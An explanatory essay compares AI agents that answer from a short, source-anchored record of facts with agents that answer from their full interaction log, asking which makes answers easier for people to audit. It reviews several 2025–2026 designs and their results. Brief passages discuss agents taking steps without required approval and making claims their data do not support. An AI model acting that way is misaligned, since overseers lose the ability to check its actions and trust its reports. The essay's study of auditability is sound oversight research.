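# Answering from a distilled epistemic state or from the full interaction trace: which makes LLM reasoning more auditable

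## What an AI agent writes down on the way to an answer

An AI agent is a computer program, built around a language model, that works through a task in many steps. It searches, opens documents and runs calculations before giving an answer, and it records these steps in a log that can be many times longer than the answer. Designers disagree about what to give the model when it writes the answer. Some give it the whole log, while others give it only a short list of the facts the agent has established, each with a pointer to where it came from. One argument for the short list is that it should make the agent's reasoning easier for a person to check.

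### The model, its context and the loop

A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. *DUCTILE* (2026), a paper on agents in engineering analysis, describes this process. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling rule picks one, the software appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. Because of the sampling, the same model can give different answers to the same input.

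The text given to a model is its context. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model. Every model has a context window, which *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines as the hard limit on how many input tokens the model can process at once. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the context to work with. It keeps no separate memory between steps, so at step 4 it can use the text of step 3 only if that text is in the context.

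On its own, a model can only produce text. To let it do more, developers give it tools, such as a search engine or a file reader. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a structured request with the name of a tool and some arguments (a tool call), and ordinary software runs the operation. That software then sends the model a new input containing the original messages, the model's request and the tool's result. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Anthropic therefore defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent works with little to no human oversight. If nobody watched the run, anyone who wants to check it later has to rely on the records.

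In an invented run that illustrates those records, a resident asks a town council's agent which firm repaired the Larkfield footbridge and whether the work stayed within budget.

1. The agent searches the council's archive for the name of the bridge. The search returns a newspaper cutting from 2019, council minutes from March 2021 and a completion report from 2022.
2. It opens the cutting, in which a councillor expects Denholm Ltd to get the job. The model writes a note: "Probably Denholm. Need the actual contract."
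3. It opens the minutes. Under item 6 the council awards the repair to Orrin & Sons and sets a budget of £460,000.
4. It queries the council's payments database for Orrin's invoices and gets nothing back.
5. It opens the completion report. Page 7 gives a final cost of £452,000, with a footnote: the figure leaves out the new lighting.
6. It answers that Orrin & Sons repaired the bridge and finished £8,000 under budget.

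The interaction trace, or trace, is the full log of the actions in such a run, their results, and any reasoning the model wrote in between. The reasoning alone, such as the note about Denholm, is the reasoning trace, which many researchers call the chain of thought. In the plain version of the loop, the model writes step 6 with everything from steps 1 to 5 in its context, including the wrong guess and the query that found nothing.

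An epistemic state, or state, is a much shorter record that the agent keeps apart from the trace. It holds what the agent takes to be established and relevant to the question. For the footbridge it might contain two lines:

- The council awarded the repair to Orrin & Sons with a budget of £460,000. (Minutes, March 2021, item 6)
- The final cost of the repair was £452,000. (Completion report, 2022, page 7)

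Each line is an entry, and the part in brackets is its anchor, which points to the place in the source. The model writes the entries itself as it works. Another model, or the same model on another run, might have included the footnote about the lighting.

### Two inputs for the same answer

The two designs differ in one symbol. Write q for the question, H for the trace (H as in history), E for the epistemic state and y for the answer. Trace-based answering is then

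$$y \sim P(y \mid q, H)$$

The wavy line means "drawn from" and the upright bar means "given". Read aloud: the model draws the answer y from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, given the question and the trace. State-only answering is

$$y \sim P(y \mid q, E)$$

or: the model draws the answer from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, given the question and the epistemic state. The formulas come, with slightly fuller notation, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, which presents an agent for reading very long documents.

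In the footbridge run, the first formula includes the Denholm guess, the empty query and the lighting footnote in the input, and any of them could shift the probabilities. The second leaves out all three, but the answer still depends indirectly on the trace because the agent wrote E on the basis of H. If an entry had included the Denholm guess, the guess could have influenced the answer through that entry. Both formulas also let the model use what it learned in training, because that knowledge is part of P. A model whose training data covered the footbridge could therefore draw on that information under either design.

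In state-only answering, the agent can consult its trace while deciding where to look next, which helps it avoid repeating a search, but it loses access to the trace when it answers. Other designs restrict access earlier. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework in which the model makes two calls at every step. The first updates a written "belief state" from the previous belief state and the latest observation; the second chooses the next action from the updated belief state, without the accumulated history. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) similarly splits the agent into two modules, one that maintains a set of short natural-language claims and one that acts. In these designs the agent relies on the short record throughout the run, so a mistake in it can misdirect the search as well as spoil the final answer.

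### What goes into the answer and what goes into storage

Both formulas describe the model's input at one moment, not what the operator stores afterwards. People easily confuse the two because in the simplest agents, the list of messages that the software sends back to the model is also the log. But an operator can give the model two entries to answer from and still save every step of the run. The pseudocode in *SCOUT* describes the trace as "discarded" before the answer, but the algorithm requires only that the answering call not receive it, so an operator could save the trace to a file without breaking anything.

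Working systems already make this separation. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that records everything that happens in a run in a "session", an append-only log to which software can add events but not rewrite old ones. The session sits outside the model's context window, and the surrounding software can fetch any part of it and reshape that part before passing it to the model. Anthropic chose this design because long tasks exceed the context window, and the usual remedies force irreversible choices about what to keep. One remedy is compaction, which replaces the agent's accumulated history with a shorter text so that it can continue. The removed messages are recoverable only if somebody stored them. Anthropic also wanted agents to recover from crashes. The post says little about inspection, but such a log serves an inspector just as well, because it can be used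 to reconstruct a whole run at any point, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*.

*APG* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's working summaries from its full records expressly to allow inspection. The tool helps agents find and repair defects in C and C++ programs by querying a database of facts about the code. It condenses the results of each query into a local summary, and the local summaries into a global one, so the model can reason without all the raw output. "Summarization does not replace the underlying records," the paper states, and the tool keeps the operations, queries, results and error messages on file.

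Conversely, an agent may answer from its entire trace, and the operator may then delete the trace, leaving an inspector with only the answer. The evidence also has to be stored during the run. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes an audit as reconstructing which records justified an action, and adds that this works only if the system recorded where its information came from at the time. Otherwise, an inspector can see the current contents of the memory but cannot recover the basis for a past action. If the council's agent later overwrote the entry on the final cost, a copy of the new state would not help explain the old answer.

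The claim that the state is easier to audit than the trace may compare what systems answer from or what they archive. A fair test of the first comparison has to archive the same material for both systems. Otherwise, a system that answers from the state and keeps everything will look better than one that answers from the trace and keeps nothing, mostly because it kept more records.

### Five questions for an inspector

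Auditability is how well an inspector can establish, from the records kept, what an answer is based on and how the agent reached it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which covers agents that delete files, send messages and make payments, distinguishes auditability from accountability and auditing. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible if it did not. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, and auditability is the property of the system that makes this work possible. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that write research reports and calls for every key claim to link to specific supporting evidence. A record can meet one paper's requirements and fail the other's. Splitting auditability into five questions is more useful than asking for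 a single verdict.

An answer could have depended on anything in the model's input when it answered, as well as on the model's training. In the footbridge example, the input contains the question plus five steps of material under trace-based answering, or the question plus two entries under state-only answering. It is much harder to establish which of these the model actually used, and there are serious doubts about the faithfulness of written reasoning, the degree to which it reflects what really produced the answer.

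*Is each item supported by its source?* The inspector opens the completion report at page 7 and looks for £452,000. Rasheed and colleagues use two measures for this question. "Provenance coverage" is the fraction of claims with a complete path back to a source. For "provenance soundness", they score how well each cited source supports its claim, from 0 to 1, and report the fraction of claim-source pairs that score above a set threshold. A citation can pass the first test and fail the second if the page exists but does not support the claim.

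*Do the items warrant the answer?* The answer could be wrong even if both entries about the footbridge are accurate. The minutes record that Orrin & Sons won the contract. The answer is that Orrin & Sons did the repair, but firms sometimes subcontract work. *VeriGraph* (2026), a design for agents that analyse data, has the model record each such inference with its premises and conclusion. A bare list of anchored entries doesn't include these inferences, so the inspector has to supply and judge them.

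*What did the agent find and leave out?* It left out Denholm and the footnote on the lighting. Omitting Denholm does no harm, since the minutes settle the matter. But if the £460,000 was meant to cover the lighting too, the bridge may well have gone over budget, and nothing in the two entries would lead an inspector to suspect it. For sources that disagree, Rasheed and colleagues propose measuring "contradiction transparency", the share of conflicts among the retrieved sources that the agent detected and reported.

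*What did the agent do, and was it allowed to?* Suppose the council lets the agent query the payments database only after a clerk approves. Step 4 then matters, even though it returned nothing and the answer doesn't depend on it. Nian and colleagues point out that checking a rule against a record has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. If the log has no field for approvals, the check gives the third outcome, however many events the log contains. They also distinguish a log that shows only that a call took place from one that preserves enough to reconstruct it, such as the wording of the query and the data returned.

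Answering all five questions also takes time. Rasheed and colleagues measure "audit effort" as the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, and they count a system as auditable only if checking takes far less effort than generating did. *LEDGER* (2026), which builds a map from an agent's conclusions back to its evidence, criticizes flat logs because the reviewer must work out by hand which evidence belongs to which conclusion. The trace of the footbridge run would fit on a page, but a real trace may contain the answers to all five questions and still take more than an afternoon to check.

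### The claim

Several groups of designers link short, explicit records to easier inspection. Lidayan and colleagues describe natural-language summaries of an agent's history as "concise and interpretable", and *VeriGraph* records inferences, which makes each step "explicit and auditable". Zhang and colleagues go further by anchoring entries to their sources and requiring the model to answer "without access to the full interaction trace". They say this limit keeps the noise of the search out of the reasoning, and they credit the anchors with making the state auditable. But the audit claim needs both, because if the model could also read the trace while answering, an inspector might follow every entry back to its source and still not know whether the answer came from the entries. With the limit and the anchors in place, Zhang and colleagues write, "any statement used in reasoning can be traced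 back to the source text".

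## The epistemic state: a short record of sourced facts

Zhang and colleagues built SCOUT to answer questions about documents as long as two million tokens, which is more than most models can take in at once. They assume that each question depends on only a small part of the document. The agent has to find that part and write it down, so that its state comes close to the smallest set of facts that would support the same answer as the whole text.

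### How SCOUT builds the state

SCOUT keeps the document as a plain text file, with no index or summary prepared in advance. The model begins with the question, an empty trace and an empty state. It then chooses one action at a time, in no fixed order.

*Foraging actions* inspect the document. Grep finds lines that contain given words, Scan locates structural features such as headings and tables, and Read returns a continuous passage. The software adds each action and its result to the trace but does not change the state.

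*Update* adds an entry to the state. In its own words, the model condenses something it has recently read into a short statement, c, and attaches an anchor, α, such as a range of line numbers. Zhang and colleagues write the entry as ⟨c, α⟩ and specify that the anchor points to a unique region of the document.

*Evaluate* checks for missing facts. In a separate call, the software gives the same model the question and the state, but not the trace, and requests output in a fixed format. The model returns a description of what is missing, which Zhang and colleagues call the gap, g, or an empty gap if it judges the state sufficient. This call can reveal that a fact is absent, but it cannot check an entry against its source because it has no access to the document.

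The loop stops when the gap is empty or the agent reaches its step limit. In both cases, the agent then answers from the state alone, so a run that hits the limit may answer from an incomplete state. The last gap would show that the state was incomplete, but SCOUT records the gap in the trace, not in the state.

Written as formulas, the three operations that come before the answer take different inputs:

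$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{choose an action:}\quad & a_t \sim \pi(a \mid q, H_t, E_t)\\
\text{Update:}\quad & E_{t+1} = \mathrm{Commit}(E_t, H_t)\\
\text{Evaluate:}\quad & g = \mathrm{DiagnoseGap}(q, E_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here t is the step number, and π is the model's way of choosing actions. The model takes the trace as input when it chooses an action or writes an entry, but not when it checks for gaps. It therefore has the trace available for any inference it makes while writing an entry, which matters a good deal in the one run that Zhang and colleagues print in detail.

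### The ContextCam run

In this run, the agent searches *ContextCam* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a paper about a system for creating images with an AI that takes account of the user's surroundings. The agent must choose from four options the most information about those surroundings that ContextCam can extract after the user switches off its location permission.

The agent checks the length of the file at step 1 and writes a plan at step 2. Over the next 16 steps it commits seven entries:

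| Entry | Step | What the agent had just done | Content, shortened | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 3 | Searched for "contextual information" | ContextCam supports five types: location, screen content, facial expression, weather and music | Lines 437–438 |
| e2 | 5 | Searched for the table of detectors | Location comes from GPS and network positioning, weather from a lookup for the user's location, and the rest from screen, camera and microphone | Table 4, lines 1810–1842 |
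| e3 | 8 | Searched for the permission rules | Without permission, the location detector and those that depend on it do not run, and the system may not infer location indirectly | Lines 5519, 5527, 5536 and 5576 |
| e4 | 12 | Read part of the system overview | The weather detector needs the location detector's output | Lines 1216–1238 |
| e5 | 15 | Read part of the limitations | The system does not fall back on IP addresses or a city typed in by the user | Lines 6350–6368 |
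| e6 | 17 | Searched for the other three detectors | Screen content, facial expression and music do not need location | Lines 1821, 1825 and 1837 |
| e7 | 18 | Committed e6 | The most ContextCam can extract is screen content, facial expression and music | None; cites e3, e4 and e5 |

(The log leaves the commits unnumbered. Gaps in the numbering show where six of them fall, and e1 appears directly after the search at step 3.)

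At step 6, after e2, the agent calls Evaluate to check for gaps, and the model lists three missing facts: what happens when the permission is off, whether weather depends on location, and whether there is any fallback. The agent then searches for each in turn, and the results become e3, e4 and e5. Two of its searches find nothing, so it reads longer passages instead. Zhang and colleagues cite this as evidence that Evaluate directs the search as well as deciding when to stop, and the run supports their reading.

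The seventh entry, e7, is a conclusion the model drew from other entries rather than a fact reported in the document, so unlike the others it has no line numbers. It is also the answer to the question. An entry is defined as a statement plus a pointer into the document, so e7 shouldn't be in the state at all. Its list of supporting entries is also incomplete. It cites e3, e4 and e5, which explain why location and weather are excluded, but the claim that exactly three types remain also depends on e1, which lists the five types, and e6, which records that the other three don't need location.

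The state already contained some inference before this. The lines that e6 cites (1821, 1825 and 1837), as far as the log quotes them, describe what each detector captures, such as the text on the user's screen. The model reasonably deduced that these detectors don't need location, but e6 records this deduction as something found in those lines.

At step 19 the agent calls Evaluate again. The model judges the state sufficient with a confidence of 0.96 and names the same three types in its explanation. It then works without access to the trace, but has little left to do except go over the reasoning again and match the three names to option C.

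So the restriction on the last step didn't protect much of the reasoning in this run, because the model had the whole trace available when it worked out the answer and wrote it into e7. If something in the trace had misled it then, the mistake would have been in the state, and hiding the trace afterwards wouldn't have removed it. The agent could instead have stopped at e6 and left the final inference to the answering call. An inspector would then know that the model drew its conclusion from six entries and its training, with no direct access to anything else. SCOUT's algorithm doesn't require the agent to stop there, and one printed example isn't enough to tell how often the agent writes its conclusion into the state.

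Zhang and colleagues describe the state from this run as a "compact proof object with clear provenance anchors". This description fits e1 to e5 fairly well, but for e7 an inspector has to check a deduction as well as look up a source.

The printed log also gives the file's size as 98 KB and its length as about 221,000 tokens, and at least one of these numbers must be wrong. A token normally takes up at least one byte, so 98 KB of text can't hold much more than 100,000 tokens, and ordinary English would come to far fewer. Neither number is in the state, so the error doesn't affect the answer, but it is a reason not to treat the published run as a perfect recording. The log also marks the passages the agent read at steps 11 and 14 as summarized, so readers of the paper can't compare e4 and e5 with the exact text the model received.

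### What the experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues tested SCOUT on two benchmarks, LooGLE-v2 and InfiniteBench. LooGLE-v2 has 1,934 questions about company reports, US legal texts, code repositories and game logs, which average about 250,000 tokens. InfiniteBench covers novels, code, long lists of numbers and short strings hidden in irrelevant text. To reduce computation, they drew a random sample of 500 questions from LooGLE-v2 and 1,000 from InfiniteBench, balanced across categories, and used the same samples for every method. They left out InfiniteBench's summarization and dialogue tasks because they considered automatic scoring of free-form answers too unreliable. They also left out one arithmetic task that almost every method fails.

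Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, SCOUT answered 78.7% of the LooGLE-v2 questions and 85.6% of the InfiniteBench questions correctly, averaged over three runs. Gemini 3 Pro, which read the documents directly, scored 68.5% and 83.9% and used roughly nine and twelve times as many tokens as SCOUT, respectively. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent using the same files and model as SCOUT, scored 63.4% and 72.7% at slightly lower cost. SCOUT was slower than Gemini 3 Pro, averaging 154 seconds per LooGLE-v2 question against 57. Both models were released in autumn 2025, and the gaps could differ with current ones.

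These comparisons involve many differences at once, including the search tools and the instructions. An ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system and test it again, gives better evidence about the state itself:

| Version of SCOUT | LooGLE-v2, % correct | InfiniteBench, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 78.2 | 85.6 |
| Without the state | 70.5 (−7.7) | 75.5 (−10.1) |
| Without anchors | 75.5 (−2.7) | 81.3 (−4.3) |
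| Without the extra file tools | 74.2 (−4.0) | 77.0 (−8.6) |
| Without access to the document | 17.7 (−60.5) | 25.4 (−60.2) |

(The complete system scores 78.2% on LooGLE-v2 here and 78.7% in the main results. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is too small to matter.)

If the two versions in each comparison had answered separate random samples of questions, the 2.7-point gain from anchors on LooGLE-v2 would be about one standard error, which is weak evidence, and the 4.3-point gain on InfiniteBench would be about two and a half. The drop from removing the state would be nearly three standard errors on LooGLE-v2 and almost six on InfiniteBench. Both versions answered the same questions, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. It seems safe to conclude that the state helps, and the anchors likely do too. Anchors may help because a model that has to give line numbers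 is less likely to write down things it didn't read. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar.

The ablation doesn't show *why* the state helps. The version without it uses the trace both for choosing actions and for answering. Removing the state therefore takes away four things together:

- the habit of writing down findings during the search
- the gap check, which takes the state as its input
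- the stopping rule, which depends on the gap check
- the restriction that hides the trace from the final call

The loss of 7.7 or 10.1 points could come from any of these. The ContextCam run suggests that a good part of the benefit came from the gap check, since it gave the agent the next thing to look for.

One could test the effect of hiding the trace by letting SCOUT finish a run as usual and then generating the answer twice, once from the state alone and once from the state plus the trace. The search and the entries would be identical, so any systematic difference in accuracy would come from hiding the trace. This needs only one more model call per question, but Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison. Their results support keeping a state but are much weaker evidence for answering from it alone.

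The benefits also depend on the model and the material. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, scored 40.8% on LooGLE-v2 when it read the documents directly and 41.2% when it used SCOUT. After Zhang and colleagues trained it on 1,200 successful runs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced on other datasets, its score with SCOUT rose to 54.2%. A model apparently needs some skill at searching and note-taking to benefit from keeping an epistemic state. They tested SCOUT only on documents in which the relevant evidence is a small fraction of the text, and they leave open how it would perform when most of a document matters.

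Zhang and colleagues argue for auditability but don't test it. They measured accuracy, token use and response time. They did not ask anyone to inspect a state, and they did not report how often the text at an anchor supports its entry. The ablation without anchors shows how anchors affect the agent's score, but not whether they help a person check the answer.

### Other short records

Several designs besides SCOUT replace or supplement the trace with a short record. The simplest is a free summary, in which the model retells its history in ordinary prose. Agent-BRACE uses separate claims, each with a stated degree of confidence. *PABU* (Jiang, Ge et al., 2026) trains a model to track its progress and decide which observations to keep. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng et al., 2026) presents EpiCompass, which organizes hypotheses and evidence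 in a tree. The table gives invented samples of how each format might record part of the footbridge run.

| Record | Sample for the footbridge | What the model receives when it acts or answers |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic state (SCOUT) | The final cost of the repair was £452,000. (Completion report, 2022, page 7) | Question, trace and state when it acts; question and state when it answers |
| Free summary | Orrin & Sons got the repair, although people had expected Denholm Ltd to win it, and the work came in under budget. | Usually the summary and the latest result |
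| Claims with confidence (Agent-BRACE) | It is probable that Orrin & Sons carried out the repair themselves. | Goal, claims and latest result |
| Progress record (PABU) | Current stage: find the final cost. Already tried: query the payments database. Saved: text of item 6 of the minutes. | The record, which includes the goal and the latest result |
| Tree of hypotheses (EpiCompass) | Hypothesis: Orrin & Sons did the repair. Belief: 0.95. Minutes: support. Payments query: neutral. | Summary of the tree and the trace |

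**Free summaries.** The sample sentence in the table has two typical faults. It presents one councillor's guess as something "people" expected, and it says "under budget" instead of giving the two figures an inspector would want to compare. Its three facts come from three documents, but it doesn't show which document each fact came from. *Agent-BRACE* criticizes summaries for running distinct facts together and for reducing several possibilities to a single best guess.

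The same paper tests this in text-based games, where an agent types commands to explore rooms, find objects or cook a meal. With the small model Qwen3-4B, Agent-BRACE completed 79.3% of the games on average, while a version that wrote free-form summaries instead of separate claims completed 45.3%. The summarizing version's record-keeping model also received no further training, whereas the normal one was trained on the games together with the model that chooses actions. A third version, which kept the separate claims but also gave the record-keeping model no further training, completed 56.7%. About two thirds of the drop therefore appeared when the training was removed, and the remaining 11 points or so when prose replaced the separate claims.

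Agent-BRACE marks every claim with a term from a seven-step scale: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. In one of the cooking games, the agent is in a pantry with a closed door to the south, and its record marks the south exit as "possible". When the agent opens the door, the label changes to "confirmed". SCOUT's entries have no such field, so a reader may be unable to tell from the wording that the model has good reason to doubt a claim.

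Agent-BRACE, on the other hand, has no anchors. A claim may include a phrase such as "as directly observed", but no pointer to the step at which the agent observed it. In the pantry example, the game's text describes the shelf as empty. The record describes it as "currently empty as observed", but the next line reads "Whether the shelf contains any items is *unknown*." *Agent-BRACE* presents this second line as proper caution, but it contradicts both the game and the line before it. A reader can tell which line is right only because the paper prints the game's text next to the record.

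The labels are informative at the top of the scale but unreliable at the bottom. A second model, which could see the true state of the game, judged at least 95% of the "confirmed" claims to be true, but also more than half of the "unknown" ones.

**Learned updates.** In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an agent in a simulated household must clean a knife and put it on the dining table. The record contains the current stage ("find the knife"), the latest observation (cabinet 3 holds a dish sponge), the actions now available, and seven actions already tried at this stage, such as opening cabinets 1, 2 and 3. The field for saved observations is empty. At each step the model decides whether to save the latest observation, restates or advances the stage, and chooses the next action. It learned to do this from successful runs in which another model had labelled the important actions, the stages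 of progress and the observations worth keeping.

Such a record is for deciding what to do next. It shows what the agent has tried, which SCOUT's state leaves out, but it doesn't include what the agent believes or why. Jiang and colleagues also state that it is not a probability estimate, so an inspector shouldn't assume that a missing claim is in doubt.

The PABU experiments show that gains attributed to a short record can come from elsewhere. In the household tasks, a small model trained in the ordinary way on full histories succeeded 48.5% of the time, while PABU succeeded 90.0% of the time. A model that still worked from the full history, but learned from the same improved choice of actions as PABU, reached 84.5%. The short record accounts for only the remaining 5.5 points, although it also halved the number of input tokens.

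EpiCompass keeps a tree of hypotheses for agents that run experiments to discover a hidden law, such as an altered law of gravity in a simulated world. Each node holds a hypothesis, a belief between 0 and 1, and a label of support, conflict or neutral for every experiment so far. The beliefs across all hypotheses add up to 1. When the agent revises a hypothesis, the link between the old and new versions records which conflicts the change resolves and which earlier results the new version no longer explains. The software assigns the labels by running each hypothesis on the past experiments and comparing its predictions with the outcomes, and the model assigns the beliefs by judgment.

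Yu and colleagues also call this tree an epistemic state, but its purpose differs from SCOUT's. By design, it keeps the losing hypotheses and the evidence against them. In the footbridge run, Denholm Ltd would have a node with a low belief, and an inspector could see why the agent had rejected it. SCOUT's state would normally contain only the finding about Orrin & Sons. The tree also lists open questions, such as experimental inputs that the agent has never varied.

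EpiCompass keeps the full interaction history in the model's input and adds a summary of the tree. When the agent first submits an answer, EpiCompass shows the model the complete tree and lets it confirm the answer, revise it or run more experiments. On a benchmark of altered physical laws, a plain agent that had only the trace recognized conflicting evidence but didn't revise its belief in 15.7% of runs, compared with 9.5% for EpiCompass. The share of runs with claims that the agent's own data didn't support fell from 25.1% to 19.8%. Yu and colleagues also say the tree lets human experts audit how the agent reached its conclusion, but like Zhang and colleagues, they didn't test this with experts.

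## When a short record can replace the full trace

EpiCompass keeps the trace in the model's context when the model answers, while SCOUT removes it. Removing the trace does no harm if the state already holds everything in the trace that matters to the answer. Such a state is called sufficient. Sufficiency can be defined precisely, but it is much harder to check whether a given state is sufficient.

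### Two definitions of sufficiency

Zhang and colleagues define sufficiency through the model's answers. Write D for the document, F(D) for all the separate facts in it, and F′ for any selection of those facts. SCOUT aims for the set

$$\mathcal{F}_q^{\star} = \arg\min_{F' \subseteq F(D)} \left\{\, |F'| \;:\; P(y \mid q, F') = P(y \mid q, F(D)) \,\right\}$$

A selection of facts is sufficient if the model gives every possible answer exactly the same probability as it would with the complete set, and we take the smallest such selection. By the same test, a state E can replace the full trace H for a question q if P(y | q, E) equals P(y | q, H) for every answer y.

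This test is strict. Suppose that with the whole footbridge trace in its context, the model would mention the lighting footnote in three answers out of ten. With only the two entries, it could never mention the footnote, so the state fails even though most of the answers would match.

The definition also compares the model's answers from the selection with its answers from the full document, not with the truth. If the model would misread the full document, a sufficient selection must reproduce the error. SCOUT's accuracy gains over direct reading therefore fit the definition poorly, because a state that corrects wrong answers has changed the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues presumably have in mind a model that could use the whole document well. In practice nobody can compute the set, and SCOUT relies on the model's judgment that nothing is missing.

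The older definition comes from control theory. Suppose a player has to find a secret number between 1 and 100 and learns after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. After six guesses, the history contains six numbers and six replies, but the player needs only the lowest and highest numbers still possible. Any two histories that leave the same range have the same best next guess, so the range can replace the history. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. More generally, the summary is a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world based on everything observed so far. Lidayan and colleagues cite a 1965 result by the control theorist Karl Johan Åström showing that the belief state is the smallest summary that still allows the best possible decisions.

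That guarantee requires a list of possible worlds and an exact rule for updating their probabilities. An agent that reads town council minutes has neither. Zhang and colleagues describe SCOUT's task in the same terms, with the document as the hidden state of the world, but a SCOUT state lists what the agent takes to be established and gives no weight to the other possibilities. It therefore isn't a belief state in Åström's sense, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

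A state that is sufficient for one question can also be useless for the next. *Context Compaction Theory* considers an agent that must write its record before it knows the question. Suppose one person has the data and another has the question. The paper proves that the shortest adequate record is as long as the shortest message from the first person that would let the second answer at the same error rate. Computer scientists call this length one-way communication complexity and have worked it out for many kinds of question. In a case study, Anthropic's compaction service was given a list of 15,000 items and was told that later questions would only ask whether a given item was on the list. Answers based on its output were hardly better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, made far fewer errors at the same size.

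SCOUT's task is easier because it is given the question before it writes the record. But Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, found that a record's score on the question it was made for doesn't reliably show how well it serves later ones. An inspector might ask such a later question, such as whether the £460,000 included the lighting.

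### The fact-store argument

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) appears to prove that a short record can be sufficient. It presents FactAgent, a search agent that keeps a store of facts in place of its history. The agent can search, assert or answer. When it asserts, it writes facts as triples, such as (James Butler, hit, Richard Grant), with a short summary of the evidence. Each new search result overwrites the previous one, so the agent loses anything it hasn't asserted by then. It answers from the question, the store and the latest search result.

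According to the paper's main text, an appendix formally proves that the store is a "sufficient statistic of the interaction history". The appendix in fact assumes this. Write h for the history, Φ(h) for what FactAgent keeps of it (the question, the latest result and the store), a for the next action, o for what the action returns, and R for the final reward, which depends on how good the answer is. Assumption 1, "semantic sufficiency", is then

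$$\Pr(o \mid h, a) = \Pr(o \mid \Phi(h), a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr(R \mid h, a) = \Pr(R \mid \Phi(h), a)$$

Two theorems depend on the assumption that the full history predicts the next search result and the reward no better than what FactAgent keeps in its store. Theorem 1 shows that the next fact-based state depends only on the current one and the action. Theorem 2 shows that the best strategy based on the store does as well as the best strategy based on the full history. Both theorems are correct if the assumption holds, but they provide no evidence that it does.

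This assumption can easily fail. Suppose the council's agent records its two facts about the footbridge, then runs one more search, which pushes the completion report out of its context. In one version of the run, the report had the footnote about the lighting, but not in another. The question, the store and the latest result are the same in both, but the answer "within budget" is more likely to be wrong in the version with the footnote. The assumption fails because the agent didn't record something relevant, and no theorem can rule that out in advance.

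The experiments also suggest that a good store depends on training. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, untrained FactAgent averaged 34.9% exact matches on seven question-answering benchmarks, slightly below the 36.4% of a simple system that searches once and answers. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful runs, raised FactAgent's average to 51.2%. On one benchmark, the share of reference facts that reached the store rose by nearly 40% in relative terms during training. Some of that rise may come from better searching, but the untrained agent's store was clearly missing many of these facts.

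### How less information can give better answers

There seems to be a paradox in the claim that a state can beat the trace it came from. Let Y be the correct answer and I(X; Y) the mutual information between a text X and Y, meaning how much an ideal reader's uncertainty about Y falls on reading X. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, gives

$$I(E;Y) \le I(H;Y)$$

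whenever the state E is computed from the trace H. Summarizing can lose information about the answer but never add any.

The ideal reader, however, has unlimited time to think. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate how real readers differ with the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt it, so in information theory the encrypted and plain versions are equally informative. A real reader learns a lot from the plain version but almost nothing from the encrypted one. Decryption therefore makes the information usable without adding any in the classical sense.

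To measure this, Xu and colleagues choose a family V of predictors that the reader is able to use. They define

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

where H with the subscript V is the average surprise of the best predictor in the family, first without any text (∅) and then with the text X. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct answer. If V contains every possible predictor, the formula reduces to ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, the data processing inequality no longer holds.

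For example, suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability before it reads anything, so its surprisal at the correct answer is 1 bit. If it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 after reading the trace and 0.9 after reading the state, its surprisal falls to about 0.51 bits with the trace and 0.15 bits with the state. It therefore gets about 0.49 bits of usable information from the trace and 0.85 from the state. The trace contains everything in the state, but the model can't extract it all in one pass.

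In SCOUT the extra computation happens during the search, so the final call starts from finished notes. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) reports a consistent result from tests of compaction on small models. On questions about recorded sessions, its smallest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, did better with a compacted history than with the full one. A 9-billion-parameter model did better with a compacted history than with a truncated one, but the paper does not claim a gain over the full history for that model. This difference would be expected if stronger models benefit less from compaction, but two models are too few to establish that.

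The theory shows only that the state can outperform the full trace, not when it will, because that depends on the model. Xu and colleagues also require that a predictor be able to ignore its input completely, so usable information is never negative. Language models can't do this, and extra text can make their answers worse.

### What small omissions add up to

State-only answering therefore exchanges some loss of information for easier reading. A simple calculation shows how large the loss can get. Suppose an answer needs four facts, all of which the agent has found, and that the agent records each with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The state is complete with probability

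$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

If the model answers correctly 95% of the time from a complete state and never from an incomplete one, its accuracy is 0.81 × 0.95, or about 0.77. State-only answering then wins only where trace-based answering would score below 77%. The threshold falls quickly as the number of facts grows:

| Facts needed | Accuracy if the agent records each fact 95% of the time | Accuracy if it records each fact 99% of the time |
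|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 94% |
| 2 | 86% | 93% |
| 4 | 77% | 91% |
| 8 | 63% | 88% |
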